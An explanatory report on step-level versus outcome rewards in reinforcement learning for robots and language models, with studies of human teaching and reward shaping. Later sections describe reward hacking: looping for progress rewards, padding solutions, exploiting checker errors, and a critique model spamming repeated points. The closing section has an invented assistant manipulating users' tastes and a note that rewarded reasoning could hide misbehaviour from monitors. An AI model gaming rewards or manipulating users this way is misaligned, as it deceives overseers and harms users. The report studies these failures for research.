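When the PRM replaced the answer check on every problem, the model did worse than with GRPO, whether the PRM scored steps or whole solutions. With the PRM only on the hardest problems, the model did better than with GRPO. Most of that gain appeared with a single score per solution, and scoring the steps separately added only 1.1 points. The main benefit came from having any reward on problems the model could not solve. The corrected version of GRPO achieved more than half of VeriGate's improvement without a PRM, and did better on MATH-500.

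A separate experiment used only the 2,969 MATH problems on which the small model had failed every attempt. Training on these with the answer check alone gave 20.0 per cent on MATH-500. VeriGate reached 35.0 per cent, and one PRM score per solution reached 36.4 per cent. A PRM can help on very hard problems, but the benefit did not depend on rewarding each step separately.

All these comparisons measure the models' accuracy after similar amounts of training, so they don't show by what factor step rewards reduced the training needed. The closest evidence is that the share of problems for which the model produced no right answer fell faster with VeriGate than with GRPO.

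Partial credit also lets a model learn from wrong answers. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. A program compared the model's steps with the calculations in the human-written solution to each problem. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, minus a penalty if the solution was much too long. A solution with two matching steps out of four got 0.5, even if its final answer was wrong.

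Each version of the model was trained for 580 steps with five solutions per problem. The table shows the accuracy on all 1,319 test problems for each mixture of rewards.

| Weight of the process reward | Weight of the answer check | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

Rewarding matching steps gave a 10-point advantage over rewarding correct answers for the same amount of training, but each figure comes from a single run. Adding a small process reward reduced accuracy by 4.5 points, while larger ones increased it. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the two rewards conflicted, but single runs may also vary by several points.

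With step rewards, solutions with wrong answers could get different scores, so the model could learn from groups in which every answer was wrong. The experiment does not test credit assignment within a solution, because GRPO applied the same advantage to every token.

The process reward also did not lead to sounder reasoning, although the paper's abstract reports more valid steps. In a sample of 45 problems, the reasoning was valid in 22 per cent of solutions after training on the process reward alone, compared with 40 per cent after training on answers and 60 per cent with the 90–10 mixture. Training only on the process reward also produced solutions about six and a half steps longer than the reference solutions. Matching a number is a weaker test than the human judgements Uesato and colleagues collected, because a step can contain the right number and still make no sense.

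### Why DeepSeek set step rewards aside

DeepSeek's R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, learned mainly from verifiable outcomes. Cui and colleagues list three obstacles to using PRMs in large-scale reinforcement learning, and say that DeepSeek had come to similar conclusions:

- It is hard to define a step and to say whether it deserves a reward. A wrong step can be useful if it rules out an approach.
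- The model learns to exploit a fixed reward model, so the PRM has to keep learning as the policy changes. An ordinary PRM would need new step labels each time.
- Collecting those labels and training the PRM add to the cost.

The first obstacle is consistent with the finding that most wrong steps in newer models' reasoning do no harm. The other two are practical problems, which PRIME avoids by learning from outcomes. None of the three rules out the possibility that accurate step rewards would reduce the amount of practice a model needs.

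Early results gave companies little reason to accept the extra cost. Setlur and colleagues note that previous step rewards based on automatic labels improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2 per cent in reinforcement learning. In the 2022 study by Uesato and colleagues, models trained with a PRM did no better than those trained with an ORM.

Label accuracy also matters more in training than in choosing among finished solutions, because a model repeatedly adjusts to whatever the PRM rewards. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that researchers should judge PRMs by how well a model learns from them, and that existing training methods depend on precise step labels that are hard to get. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that adding up imperfect rewards over later steps also adds up their errors. In VeriGate, adding up later scores still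 raised the small model's average from 25.3 to 27.8 per cent, but VeriGate used the PRM only when all answers were wrong, which limited the damage from the PRM's errors.

### What the savings leave out

The five recent methods get their step rewards from different sources, and each has costs that its main comparison does not include.

| Study | Source of the step reward | Measure of practice | Cost outside that measure |
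|---|---|---|---|
| Setlur and colleagues | estimate from a model's continuations and the answer key | training iterations | continuations used to train the checker |
| Cui and colleagues | estimate from final outcomes | training steps | running and training a second language model |
| Tsao and colleagues | estimate from past successes and failures | environment steps | training a classifier |
| Agrawal and colleagues | a PRM's judgement | fixed number of training steps | training and running the PRM |
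| Palandye and colleagues | match with human-written solutions | fixed number of training steps | writing the solutions |

The uncounted work matters most for Setlur and colleagues, because continuations are themselves a form of practice. In an invented example, training on outcomes takes 600,000 solutions and training with progress rewards takes 100,000, a sixfold saving. To train the checker, the researchers might collect 20,000 solutions of six steps each, with four continuations per step. If each of the 480,000 continuations is half as long as a full solution, the checker's data takes as much writing as 260,000 solutions. The total is then 360,000, and the saving falls to about 1.7-fold. A team could spread the extra work over several training runs by reusing the checker. For Tsao and colleagues, the uncounted work is computing, which is usually less expensive than practice on a real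 robot.

No person judged individual steps in any of the five studies. People supplied answer keys, written solutions and, for the real robot arm, a signal when a task was complete. The studies therefore show that rewards for parts of an attempt can speed up learning, but not how much practice human feedback on those parts would save. The language models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. A larger model that solves more of its training problems would less often produce a group of answers that are all wrong.

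## Is this how people teach?

People who train an animal or a robot usually judge it while it works and expect more of it as it improves. The two main studies reproduce only part of this. Lee and colleagues introduced PEBBLE with the remark that an effective teacher guides students "according to their progress" and gives increasingly advanced instruction. Their remark combines three claims:

1. Feedback comes during the work.
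2. The teacher's standard rises as the learner improves.
3. Tasks come in order of difficulty.

A piano teacher may correct wrong notes during a lesson, assign scales before sonatas, and raise the standard as the student improves, praising a halting performance in the first month but criticising the same performance a year later. A changing standard matters in reinforcement learning too, because an algorithm that assumes a fixed one can misinterpret the teacher's feedback.

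### Shaping and curricula

Psychologists call the second practice shaping, a term from B. F. Skinner's work on animal learning. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) defines it as rewarding successively better approximations of the target behaviour. A trainer teaching a dog to ring a bell first gives it a treat for approaching the bell, then only for touching it, and finally only for ringing it. A dog that got treats only for ringing the bell might never earn one. In reinforcement learning, "shaping" often has the narrower meaning of adding rewards to those of the task itself.

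A curriculum changes the task rather than the standard for judging it. Curriculum learning, the subject of a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, arranges examples or tasks to match what the learner can currently do. A child who learns to add whole numbers before fractions is following a curriculum, even if the teacher marks both equally strictly.

### Training a program with two keys

Knox and Stone built TAMER, which lets a person train a program with one key for approval and one for disapproval. The program predicts how much the trainer would approve of each possible action, takes the action with the highest prediction, and uses each key press to correct its predictions. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, but TAMER uses only the approval for the current action and leaves most of the credit assignment to the trainer, on the assumption that an attentive trainer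 has already considered where the action leads.

The program still has to work out which action a key press refers to. In Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb out, and it takes a new action every 150 milliseconds. No one can respond that fast, so TAMER assumes the trainer is reacting to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. If a key press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

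Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, where each action places one piece. After two practice runs, they trained a new player that cleared about 66 lines per game by its third game. An earlier program that learned from the game's score had cleared 5 lines by that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. The best programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the first hundred or more. Knox and Stone told trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of training.

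The Tetris programs came from different research groups and differed in many ways, so Mountain Car is a fairer test. On that task, Knox and Stone compared TAMER with a standard algorithm that used the same kind of model and the same features. The algorithm received a reward of −1 at every step until the car reached the goal, whether or not the action had helped. With 19 trainers, TAMER did better on average than a version of the algorithm tuned to learn within three episodes. For the first five episodes, it also did better than a version tuned over twenty episodes, and after that the two were about equal. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

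This is some of the most direct evidence that people's judgements of parts of an episode can reduce the amount of practice an agent needs. The robot and language-model studies above did not measure this effect. But the task is small, the advantage over the better-tuned comparison method was brief, and someone had to watch the car throughout training.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, but had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them but took a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants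 knew which kind of dog they had and saw examples of its behaviour first.

Participants rated each step a dog took on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (treats). The dogs' moves were fixed in advance. Each dog behaved in its usual way for two rounds, and in the third round every dog took the detour. All participants therefore rated the same first step in the third round, and only the dog's earlier behavior differed.

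MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage function:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here Q is the learner's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy π, and V is its expected return if it follows π from state s onward. The advantage is how much better or worse the action is than the learner's usual behaviour, much as GRPO compares each solution with the average of its group. In an invented example, crossing the green squares is worth 2 points, the detour 5 and the shortest permitted route 8. The table shows the detour's advantage in this example beside the feedback people gave.

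| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 5 − 2 = +3 | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | 5 − 5 = 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | 5 − 8 = −3 | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it when it was not. The middle row fits the formula less well, because a dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet participants punished it at least as much as a good dog that had got worse. Perhaps they expected progress and treated a lack of it as failure. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups could be chance, but the "bad" group clearly differed from both.

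The advantage also shrinks as the learner improves. If the dog takes the detour and the shortest route equally often, its usual behaviour is worth 6.5 points and the shortest route has an advantage of 1.5. Once the dog always takes the shortest route, the advantage is zero. A trainer who follows this pattern praises a good action less and less until no praise is needed.

When a trainer gives less praise, a program that treats each judgement as a fixed score can stop choosing the correct action. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this by using TAMER to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and they also taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. The small reward had lowered TAMER's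 estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving.

Their own algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as the advantage and uses it directly in a policy-gradient update:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α is the step size and f is the trainer's feedback. Any positive f, however small, makes the action more likely, and an f of zero changes nothing, so weaker praise cannot undo what the policy has already learned.

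COACH also lets the trainer decide how much behaviour a judgement covers. The TurtleBot acted every 33 milliseconds, and its trainer could give −1, +1 or +4. With −1 or +1, the credit for earlier actions halved about every half second going back in time. With +4, it halved only every four minutes or nearly so, which let the trainer reward a long sequence at once.

In a test of COACH, the trainer first taught a robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave feedback of +4 for the whole sequence. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. Animal trainers call this method lure training. COACH learned this and four other behaviours in less than two minutes each, or fewer than about 3,700 actions, while TAMER learned only the three simplest.

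The robot results are weaker evidence than the experiment with the virtual dog, because the only trainer was one of the researchers and the only reported measurement was training time. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) later reports that COACH can perform below its best even when the feedback is the advantage. It proposes a version that works episode by episode and proves that this version converges. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) notes that the kind of feedback people give can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions, and that these algorithms depend heavily on assuming the right kind.

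### Rewards as messages

A treat can be a reward that the learner wants more of, or a message that its last action was right. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested which of the two uses people intend. They asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Each person saw 24 dogs make one move each and responded to every move with anything from a mild shock to treats.

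Someone who uses rewards as incentives to train a dog has to make sure that it cannot gain a net reward by walking in a circle. Yet 36 of the 39 people gave feedback that added up to a net reward on one circular route. They seemed to think that dogs consider future rewards, because 92 per cent said a dog would choose two scoldings followed by four rounds of praise over nothing. Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, and another 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Only one person gave feedback that fitted the idea of rewards as incentives.

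In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. Its moves were again fixed in advance, and it improved until it made no mistakes on the sixth and seventh days. Participants' ratings of its ability closely followed its true ability (average correlation 0.93). As training went on, they gave smaller rewards for the same correct steps, though these stayed positive. This supports the claim that people adjust their feedback to the learner's progress. Everyone saw the same moves, so differences in the dog's behaviour cannot explain the drop in rewards.

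*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended this work to three sets of experiments. In the last set, people taught working algorithms, some of which treated feedback as reward and others as messages. In all three sets, people strongly tended to use feedback as messages. Learners seem to see feedback this way too. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) reports that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

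Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) found that some trainers withhold feedback deliberately, so even silence can carry information. The researchers designed algorithms that take each trainer's strategy into account. TAMER and COACH make no change when the trainer is silent, so they lose that information.

These findings also bear on how a reward model should interpret a judgement. Partial return scores a clip by adding up its rewards. Regret scores it by how good or bad each decision was, which is closer to how Ho and colleagues' participants gave feedback. But regret compares each decision with the best possible one, which is a fixed standard. The advantage function compares it with the agent's current behaviour, so a trainer can praise a decision early in training and criticise the same decision once the agent has improved.

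### How closely the two main studies resemble teaching

In PEBBLE, the teacher gives feedback during learning, but in sessions. In Lee and colleagues' walking tasks, a session came every 20,000 steps, or about every twenty episodes. On the Walker task, with a budget of 1,400 comparisons, the teacher received 140 per session, which would take a person about nine minutes at four seconds each. The robot then practised alone until the next session. A COACH trainer, by contrast, responds within about a second.

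The comparisons also change as the robot improves. An early one might be between lying still and crawling, and a later one between crawling and walking. Each answer then favours a better approximation of walking, which is similar to shaping. But the scripted teacher keeps the same standard, so it would give the same answer about a given pair at any point in training.

With comparisons, the same ranking of behaviours can guide the robot at every stage. A trainer who used thumbs up and thumbs down to shape the robot would call crawling good at first and bad later, and a reward model trained on both labels would have contradictory data. "Crawling is better than lying still" and "walking is better than crawling" can both be true, for example if lying still has a reward of 0, crawling 1 and walking 2. PEBBLE can therefore apply its latest reward model to old experience without discarding the early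 feedback. This works as long as people judge the behaviour in each clip and not how much the robot has improved since the last session.

PEBBLE has no curriculum. The task stays the same throughout, and the algorithm chooses which clips the person compares. Someone teaching Quadruped to wave a leg could favour clips in which it balances on three legs, much as raters in 2017 gave credit for standing up in Ant and for catching up with cars in Enduro. But the teacher could not ask to see such clips or set balancing as a first exercise.

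The feedback in the study by Uesato and colleagues is more like correcting homework. Annotators marked finished solutions using one definition of a major mistake, and the study did not arrange the problems from easy to hard. PRM-RL did give the model feedback as it worked, but that feedback was based on human judgements of older solutions. The study came closest to following the learner's progress in choosing which solutions to mark, since they all came from problems the model usually got wrong.

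### A curriculum from other people's preferences

A curriculum can also arise without a teacher who plans it. In August 2026, Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained simulated robots for groups of scripted users who wanted different things, such as different running speeds. Each user had a separate reward model. Starting from a random policy, a robot can learn to run slowly much more easily than it can learn to run fast. Kim and Choi's method, CurriPO, therefore uses the policies trained for easy users as starting points for harder ones:

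1. Test every stored policy briefly and score it with every user's reward model. The score is the share of clips in a reference collection that the policy matches or beats.
2. Set aside users for whom no stored policy scores at least 0.6, since their goals are still out of reach.
3. Among the rest, pick the user whose best policy has the lowest score.
4. Train that policy further on this user's reward model for 400,000 steps, with a penalty for changing too much, and store the result.

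Suppose three users want speeds of 1, 3 and 5, and the best stored policies score 0.95, 0.65 and 0.30 for them. CurriPO trains for the second user next. If the new policy scores 0.62 for the third user, that user's goal becomes attainable.

The table compares CurriPO with training a separate policy for each user on the same reward models. Satisfaction is measured on the Half-Cheetah speed task, and a score of 1 would mean that every user always got exactly the behaviour they wanted. The total for separate training is 1.2 million steps per user multiplied by the number of users.

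| Users | Method | Practice steps | Training time | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | separate training | 14.4 million | 2.6 hours | 0.34 |
| 12 | CurriPO | at most 9.6 million | 1.1 hours | 0.51 |
| 100 | separate training | 120 million | 22 hours | 0.35 |
| 100 | CurriPO | at most 9.6 million | 1.6 hours | 0.51 |

Across all the tasks, satisfaction was 1.2 to 2.1 times as high as with the best rival method. Much of the saving in practice comes from letting users share policies, so it grows with the size of the group. When Kim and Choi scrambled the order of training for hard targets, satisfaction fell sharply, and it fell more for harder targets. Separate training on a target speed of 5 produced a satisfaction of only 0.001, even after 3.2 million steps.

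CurriPO reduced the amount of practice needed, but not the number of labels. It used the same reward models as separate training, and each model had to predict its user's choices with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The table also excludes the training behind the reference collection, which came from ten policies trained for 600,000 steps each, or six million steps per task. For a single person who wants a fast runner, the method could increase the number of labels, because someone would first have to supply preferences for the slower speeds.

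## When does feedback on parts teach the wrong thing?

A learner rewarded for progress may collect more total reward by repeating the same progress than by finishing the task. A 1999 theorem gives a condition that prevents this, but feedback from people rarely meets it, and neither do the raw scores of most step checkers. Raters can also misjudge part of an attempt when its value depends on something they can't see. Judging each action separately may still be safer, because judging results gives a learner a reason to interfere with its judges.

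### A robot that never arrives

Suppose a robot starts ten steps from its goal and has 100 steps per episode. Reaching the goal earns 5 points and ends the episode. To speed up learning, the trainer adds 1 point for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. Walking straight to the goal earns 10 + 5 = 15 points. Stepping forward and back for all 100 steps earns 50, because half the steps are towards the goal. The robot earns the most by stepping forward and back 45 times and then walking to the goal in its last ten steps, for a total of 45 + 10 + 5 = 60 points.

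In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for making progress towards a goal on a simulated bicycle. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward on every lap. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem with a robot footballer. If the robot gets a bonus for reaching the ball, it can collect more reward by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

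The trainer's judgements in the first example are all correct, since each step forward brings the robot closer to the goal, but they can still mislead a learner that adds up rewards over many steps. A learner that considers only the reward for its next step, as TAMER does, walks straight to the goal, because a step forward pays 1 and a step back pays 0. A learner that looks further ahead may step back and forth instead, depending on how much it discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the straight walk is worth 8.5 points and stepping back and forth 5.3, so the robot still heads for the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the straight walk is worth 14.1 points and stepping back and forth 31.9, so the robot does better by stepping back and forth.

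### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. The trainer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards a move from s to s′ by

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. In the example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, and let γ be 1. A step towards the goal still earns 1 point, but a step back now costs 1, so the two cancel.

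| Added reward | Straight to the goal | Back and forth for 100 steps | Back and forth for 90 steps, then to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a step forward, 0 for a step back | 15 | 50 | 60 |
| Difference in potential | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The robot no longer gains anything by going back and forth, but it also loses nothing if it eventually arrives. This is correct because the original task gave 5 points no matter when the robot arrived. If γ is below 1, arriving early is worth more than arriving late, with or without the added reward.

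The same cancelling happens on any route. Over an episode of T steps, the added rewards come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. A hiker's climbs and descents add up in the same way: whatever the path, they come to the difference in height between its two ends. In the example, every route that reaches the goal collects exactly 10 points of added reward.

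Ng and colleagues proved that the best policy under the combined reward is also the best policy for the original task. They also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy rank highest, unless the trainer knows more about the task. Some tasks allow other additions, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows which changes are harmless in a given task.

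The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that rewards of this kind made training converge only marginally faster than ordinary shaping did. They tolerated changes in the size of the rewards much better, so an engineer would need less trial and error to set them. The method also requires a good potential, and a trainer who could write down how promising every state is would have little need to give feedback.

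The rewards people give do not cancel out when a learner returns to where it started. For the rewards to cancel, a trainer who gives a dog 20 points for approaching a door would have to take away 20 whenever it moved the same distance back. In the dog-training experiment by Ho and colleagues, nearly everyone gave a net positive reward for a circular route. People also praise the same step less as the learner improves, which no fixed potential can reproduce. Rewards from a model trained on comparisons may not cancel either, because nothing in its training requires them to.

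### Reasoning that goes on too long

When each line of a solution is rewarded, a language model can increase its total reward by writing more lines, even if they are worse. Suppose a process reward model (PRM) scores each line from 0 to 1 and the learning algorithm adds up the scores. A sound six-line solution that scores 0.9 per line gets 5.4, while a rambling twelve-line solution that averages 0.6 per line gets 7.2.

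Averaging the step scores can still reward padding. If the four lines of a solution score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. Adding six lines that restate the question, each scoring a perfect 1, raises it to 0.8. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a case in which the average step score made up 40 per cent of the reward and a verdict on the solution made up the other 60 per cent. The reward and the number of steps rose together during training. Under a different reward with no penalty on the number of steps, solutions shrank to a single step.

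Whole-solution verdicts from a trained checker were no safer than feedback on parts. *ScalePRM* describes runs that used only such verdicts. Models trained against two of the checkers reached a perfect training reward within 50 to 100 training steps by exploiting the checkers' errors. With a third checker, an outcome reward model (ORM), training suddenly collapsed at about step 400. These failures come from relying on a model's judgement, whether it judges parts or whole solutions.

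Adding up step scores also causes a problem if some kinds of line score higher than others. Lines that discuss how to approach a problem, for example, are harder to fault than calculations. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that summed scores made a model write more of this discussion and fewer attempts at a solution. The paper instead bases credit on the lowest step score. If three lines score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, adding five filler lines at 0.9 raises the total from 1.9 to 6.4, but the lowest score remains 0.2.

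GRPO and similar algorithms subtract a baseline from rewards so that only above-average solutions are reinforced. *Stop Summation* reports that subtracting the baseline from every step can teach a model to write too little. If two solutions each have a total score of 3 and the baseline is 0.4 per step, a five-step solution ends up at 1 and a ten-step solution at −1. The model learned to write as little as possible, and eventually answered mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Another run, on a 7-billion-parameter model with the weight of the step rewards doubled, collapsed at training step 365 even though the model was also getting rewards from an answer check.

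Setlur and colleagues rewarded progress, which avoids the loop in principle. Their reward for a step is a difference in potential, with γ = 1 and the chance of reaching the right answer as Φ, so padding of any length earns nothing. But the rewards cancel exactly only if the estimated chances are exact, and a checker's errors in estimating progress can add up.

### When step scores rise and results fall

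*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (October 2026) studied video-editing agents that received step rewards from a judge model for useful habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on the work so far. After 30 updates, the step rewards were still rising, but the rewards for finished edits had begun to fall. The agent was using its limited number of interactions per task on behaviour that the judge rewarded. It kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before it committed to a result.

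The study eased the problem by reducing the weight of the step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30, so that only results counted from then on. The agent kept the habits it had picked up, and it reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than it did with a fixed weight. Step rewards may therefore help most early in training, when successes are rare, and do harm later.

Human-written feedback can have the same problem. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques of answers, and rewarded it for making the same points as human critics. The reward was at first recall, the share of the human critics' points that the model also made. If the human critics raised three points and the model raised thirty, including those three, its recall was perfect. The model learned to produce far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got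 worse.

The researchers switched to F1, a score that also falls when the model makes points the humans did not. In the invented example, F1 would be 0.18. Later in training, the model began to repeat criticisms, presumably because each copy counted as another match. Its responses grew extremely long and its step reward rose, while its outcome reward declined. The researchers then had the comparison program check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques.

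### Fluent solutions to the wrong problem

A wrong solution can also earn a high score without any padding. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a model that had to find the largest possible value of

$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 0.75. Everything else in the solution was tidy and consistent, and a PRM gave it 0.736, when the average for wrong solutions to that problem was 0.643. If training used these scores directly, it would encourage this solution and most of the other wrong ones too.

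Their method, PROGRS, subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions from each wrong solution and leaves the right ones alone. It then adds the result to the usual advantage from the answer check:

$$A_i=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda\,\tilde S_i$$

Here S̃ is the adjusted score and λ is a weight. Suppose all four solutions in a group are wrong and score 0.736, 0.700, 0.600 and 0.536. The model learns nothing from the answer check, and raw scores would make all four solutions more likely. After subtracting their mean, the scores are +0.093, +0.057, −0.043 and −0.107, so the model learns to prefer the first two solutions to the last two.

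The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which wrote eight solutions to each training problem. The table shows the share of right answers on four of the six test sets.

| Reward | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 68.4% | 31.3% | 14.6% | 48.8% |
| Answer check and raw step scores | 67.8% | 30.8% | 20.2% | 54.0% |
| Answer check and adjusted step scores (PROGRS) | 74.9% | 35.1% | 22.1% | 59.0% |

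Subtracting the average from the step scores raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 7 points. Without the subtraction, the model did slightly worse there than with no step scores, and its answers to problems from the 2025 AIME, a hard competition, grew from 1,157 to 1,274 tokens on average. But across the six test sets, raw step scores did better than the answer check alone on three and worse on three. In a separate comparison with four solutions per problem, ordinary rewards for each step gave 65.7 per cent on MATH-500 and PROGRS gave 74.1 per cent.

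PROGRS had less of an advantage with a larger model of 7 billion parameters. It scored highest on three of the six test sets, but on AMC it got 57 per cent, while the best model trained on answers alone got 66. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues also note that their efficiency figures leave out most of the computation needed to run the PRM. PROGRS still relies on the PRM to rank wrong solutions sensibly. In the four-solution example, the solution with the false assumption still gets the largest boost, though a much smaller one than before. Potential-based rewards are proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but none of these remedies comes with such a proof.

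### Parts that raters cannot judge

Human raters can also go wrong when a clip contains too little information. Confusing clips may explain why the program trained by Christiano and colleagues failed at Qbert with human labels. With labels from a script, which only had to count the points in each clip, the same method eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's own score, though it took longer. The program could therefore learn the game from comparisons, which suggests that the human labels were the problem. Raters had to understand what was happening from a second or two of play.

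This explanation is tentative, and Yuan and colleagues later showed that people can give useful labels for Qbert in other conditions. Longer clips or better instructions might have been enough to fix the original experiment.

Other properties don't show up in a video of any length. In their tests, Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint forces from the simulated robots' built-in rewards because raters cannot see those forces. Without such a penalty, a physical robot might learn a gait that looks fine on video but wears out its motors.

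Moves that look bad but help later are an even harder case. Suppose a robot stands 2 metres from its goal, with a wall in between. To get round it, the robot has to take four one-metre steps away from the goal and then six towards it. A rater who judges each step by distance will criticise the first four. If the robot considers only the next judgement, it stays at the wall. If it adds up differences in potential, the detour earns −4 + 6 + 5 = 7 points, so looking ahead gets it past the wall. A rater who knows the way round could also solve the problem by praising the first step of the detour.

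Ignoring future rewards protects a learner from loops, but makes it depend on the rater's foresight. In some tasks, nobody has enough foresight. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip. A program can measure the area and power consumption of a finished layout, and a learner can improve its designs from those numbers alone. A rater would need detailed expert knowledge of chip design to judge a single placement. They suggest that experts, training for raters or help from AI systems could extend what people can judge, but say that outcome feedback is usually better when the measure of success is reliable and complete.

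### Does judging each action remove the incentive to tamper?

When the measure of success is unreliable, a learner may be able to get better ratings by corrupting the source of its feedback. AI safety researchers call this tampering. Uesato and colleagues argue that judging each action on its own merits removes the incentive to tamper.

The paper's example is an assistant that deals with the same users repeatedly and learns to maximise their total satisfaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate its ordinary advice 6 out of 10 every day, for a total of 60 over ten days. It could instead spend the first day nudging users towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. They find this odd and rate it 4, but then rate its advice 9 on each of the other nine days, for a total of 85. A learner that maximises the total will therefore manipulate them.

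Now suppose users rate each action separately and the learner uses each rating only to adjust the rated action. The nudge gets a 4 and ordinary advice gets a 6, so the learner gives ordinary advice. The nudge raises ratings on later days, but those ratings are credited to the later actions, so they don't make the learner more likely to repeat the nudge.

Uesato and colleagues doubt that it would be enough to keep outcome feedback and penalise tampering whenever someone spots it, because some tampering is hard to detect. It is difficult to measure whether an assistant has changed what its users want, and many decisions that look harmless can add up to a large effect. Penalties might therefore remove only the obvious cases.

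The argument covers only the incentive to manipulate. If users liked the nudge and rated it 7, the learner would choose it even when each action counted separately. The manipulation would be accidental, because nothing in the learner's training rewards the later effect, but the users would be no better off. A single action can also deceive the person judging it, for instance with a persuasive but false explanation.

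A second condition is that raters must judge the action itself, not the result they expect from it. If a rater gave the nudge a high score because satisfaction tends to rise afterwards, the incentive would return. Uesato and colleagues similarly note that a person who evaluates a step may be relying on its outcome. By this standard, many of the automatic step rewards described above are outcome feedback. Labels from continuations and rewards for progress may help with credit assignment, but both depend on final answers, so neither protects against that incentive.

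The argument also requires that the learner not add up later judgements, and the main robot studies don't meet this condition. PEBBLE learns from judgements of one-second snippets, but the robot maximises the sum of predicted rewards over many steps. Training would still reinforce an early action that led to undeservedly high rewards later. PRM-RL comes closer to what the argument requires, because it treats each line of a solution as a separate episode. But its model solves school mathematics problems and has no users to manipulate, and Uesato and colleagues list the benefit among those that nobody had yet confirmed by experiment.

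Language models pose a further difficulty because their written steps may not show how they reached their answers. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of the reasoning happens in the network's internal calculations. Rewarding steps that look good could therefore change what a model writes without changing how it decides, and people who read its reasoning for signs of misbehaviour would lose a source of warning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026 recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders during reinforcement learning. This limits where developers who follow the guidelines can use step feedback.
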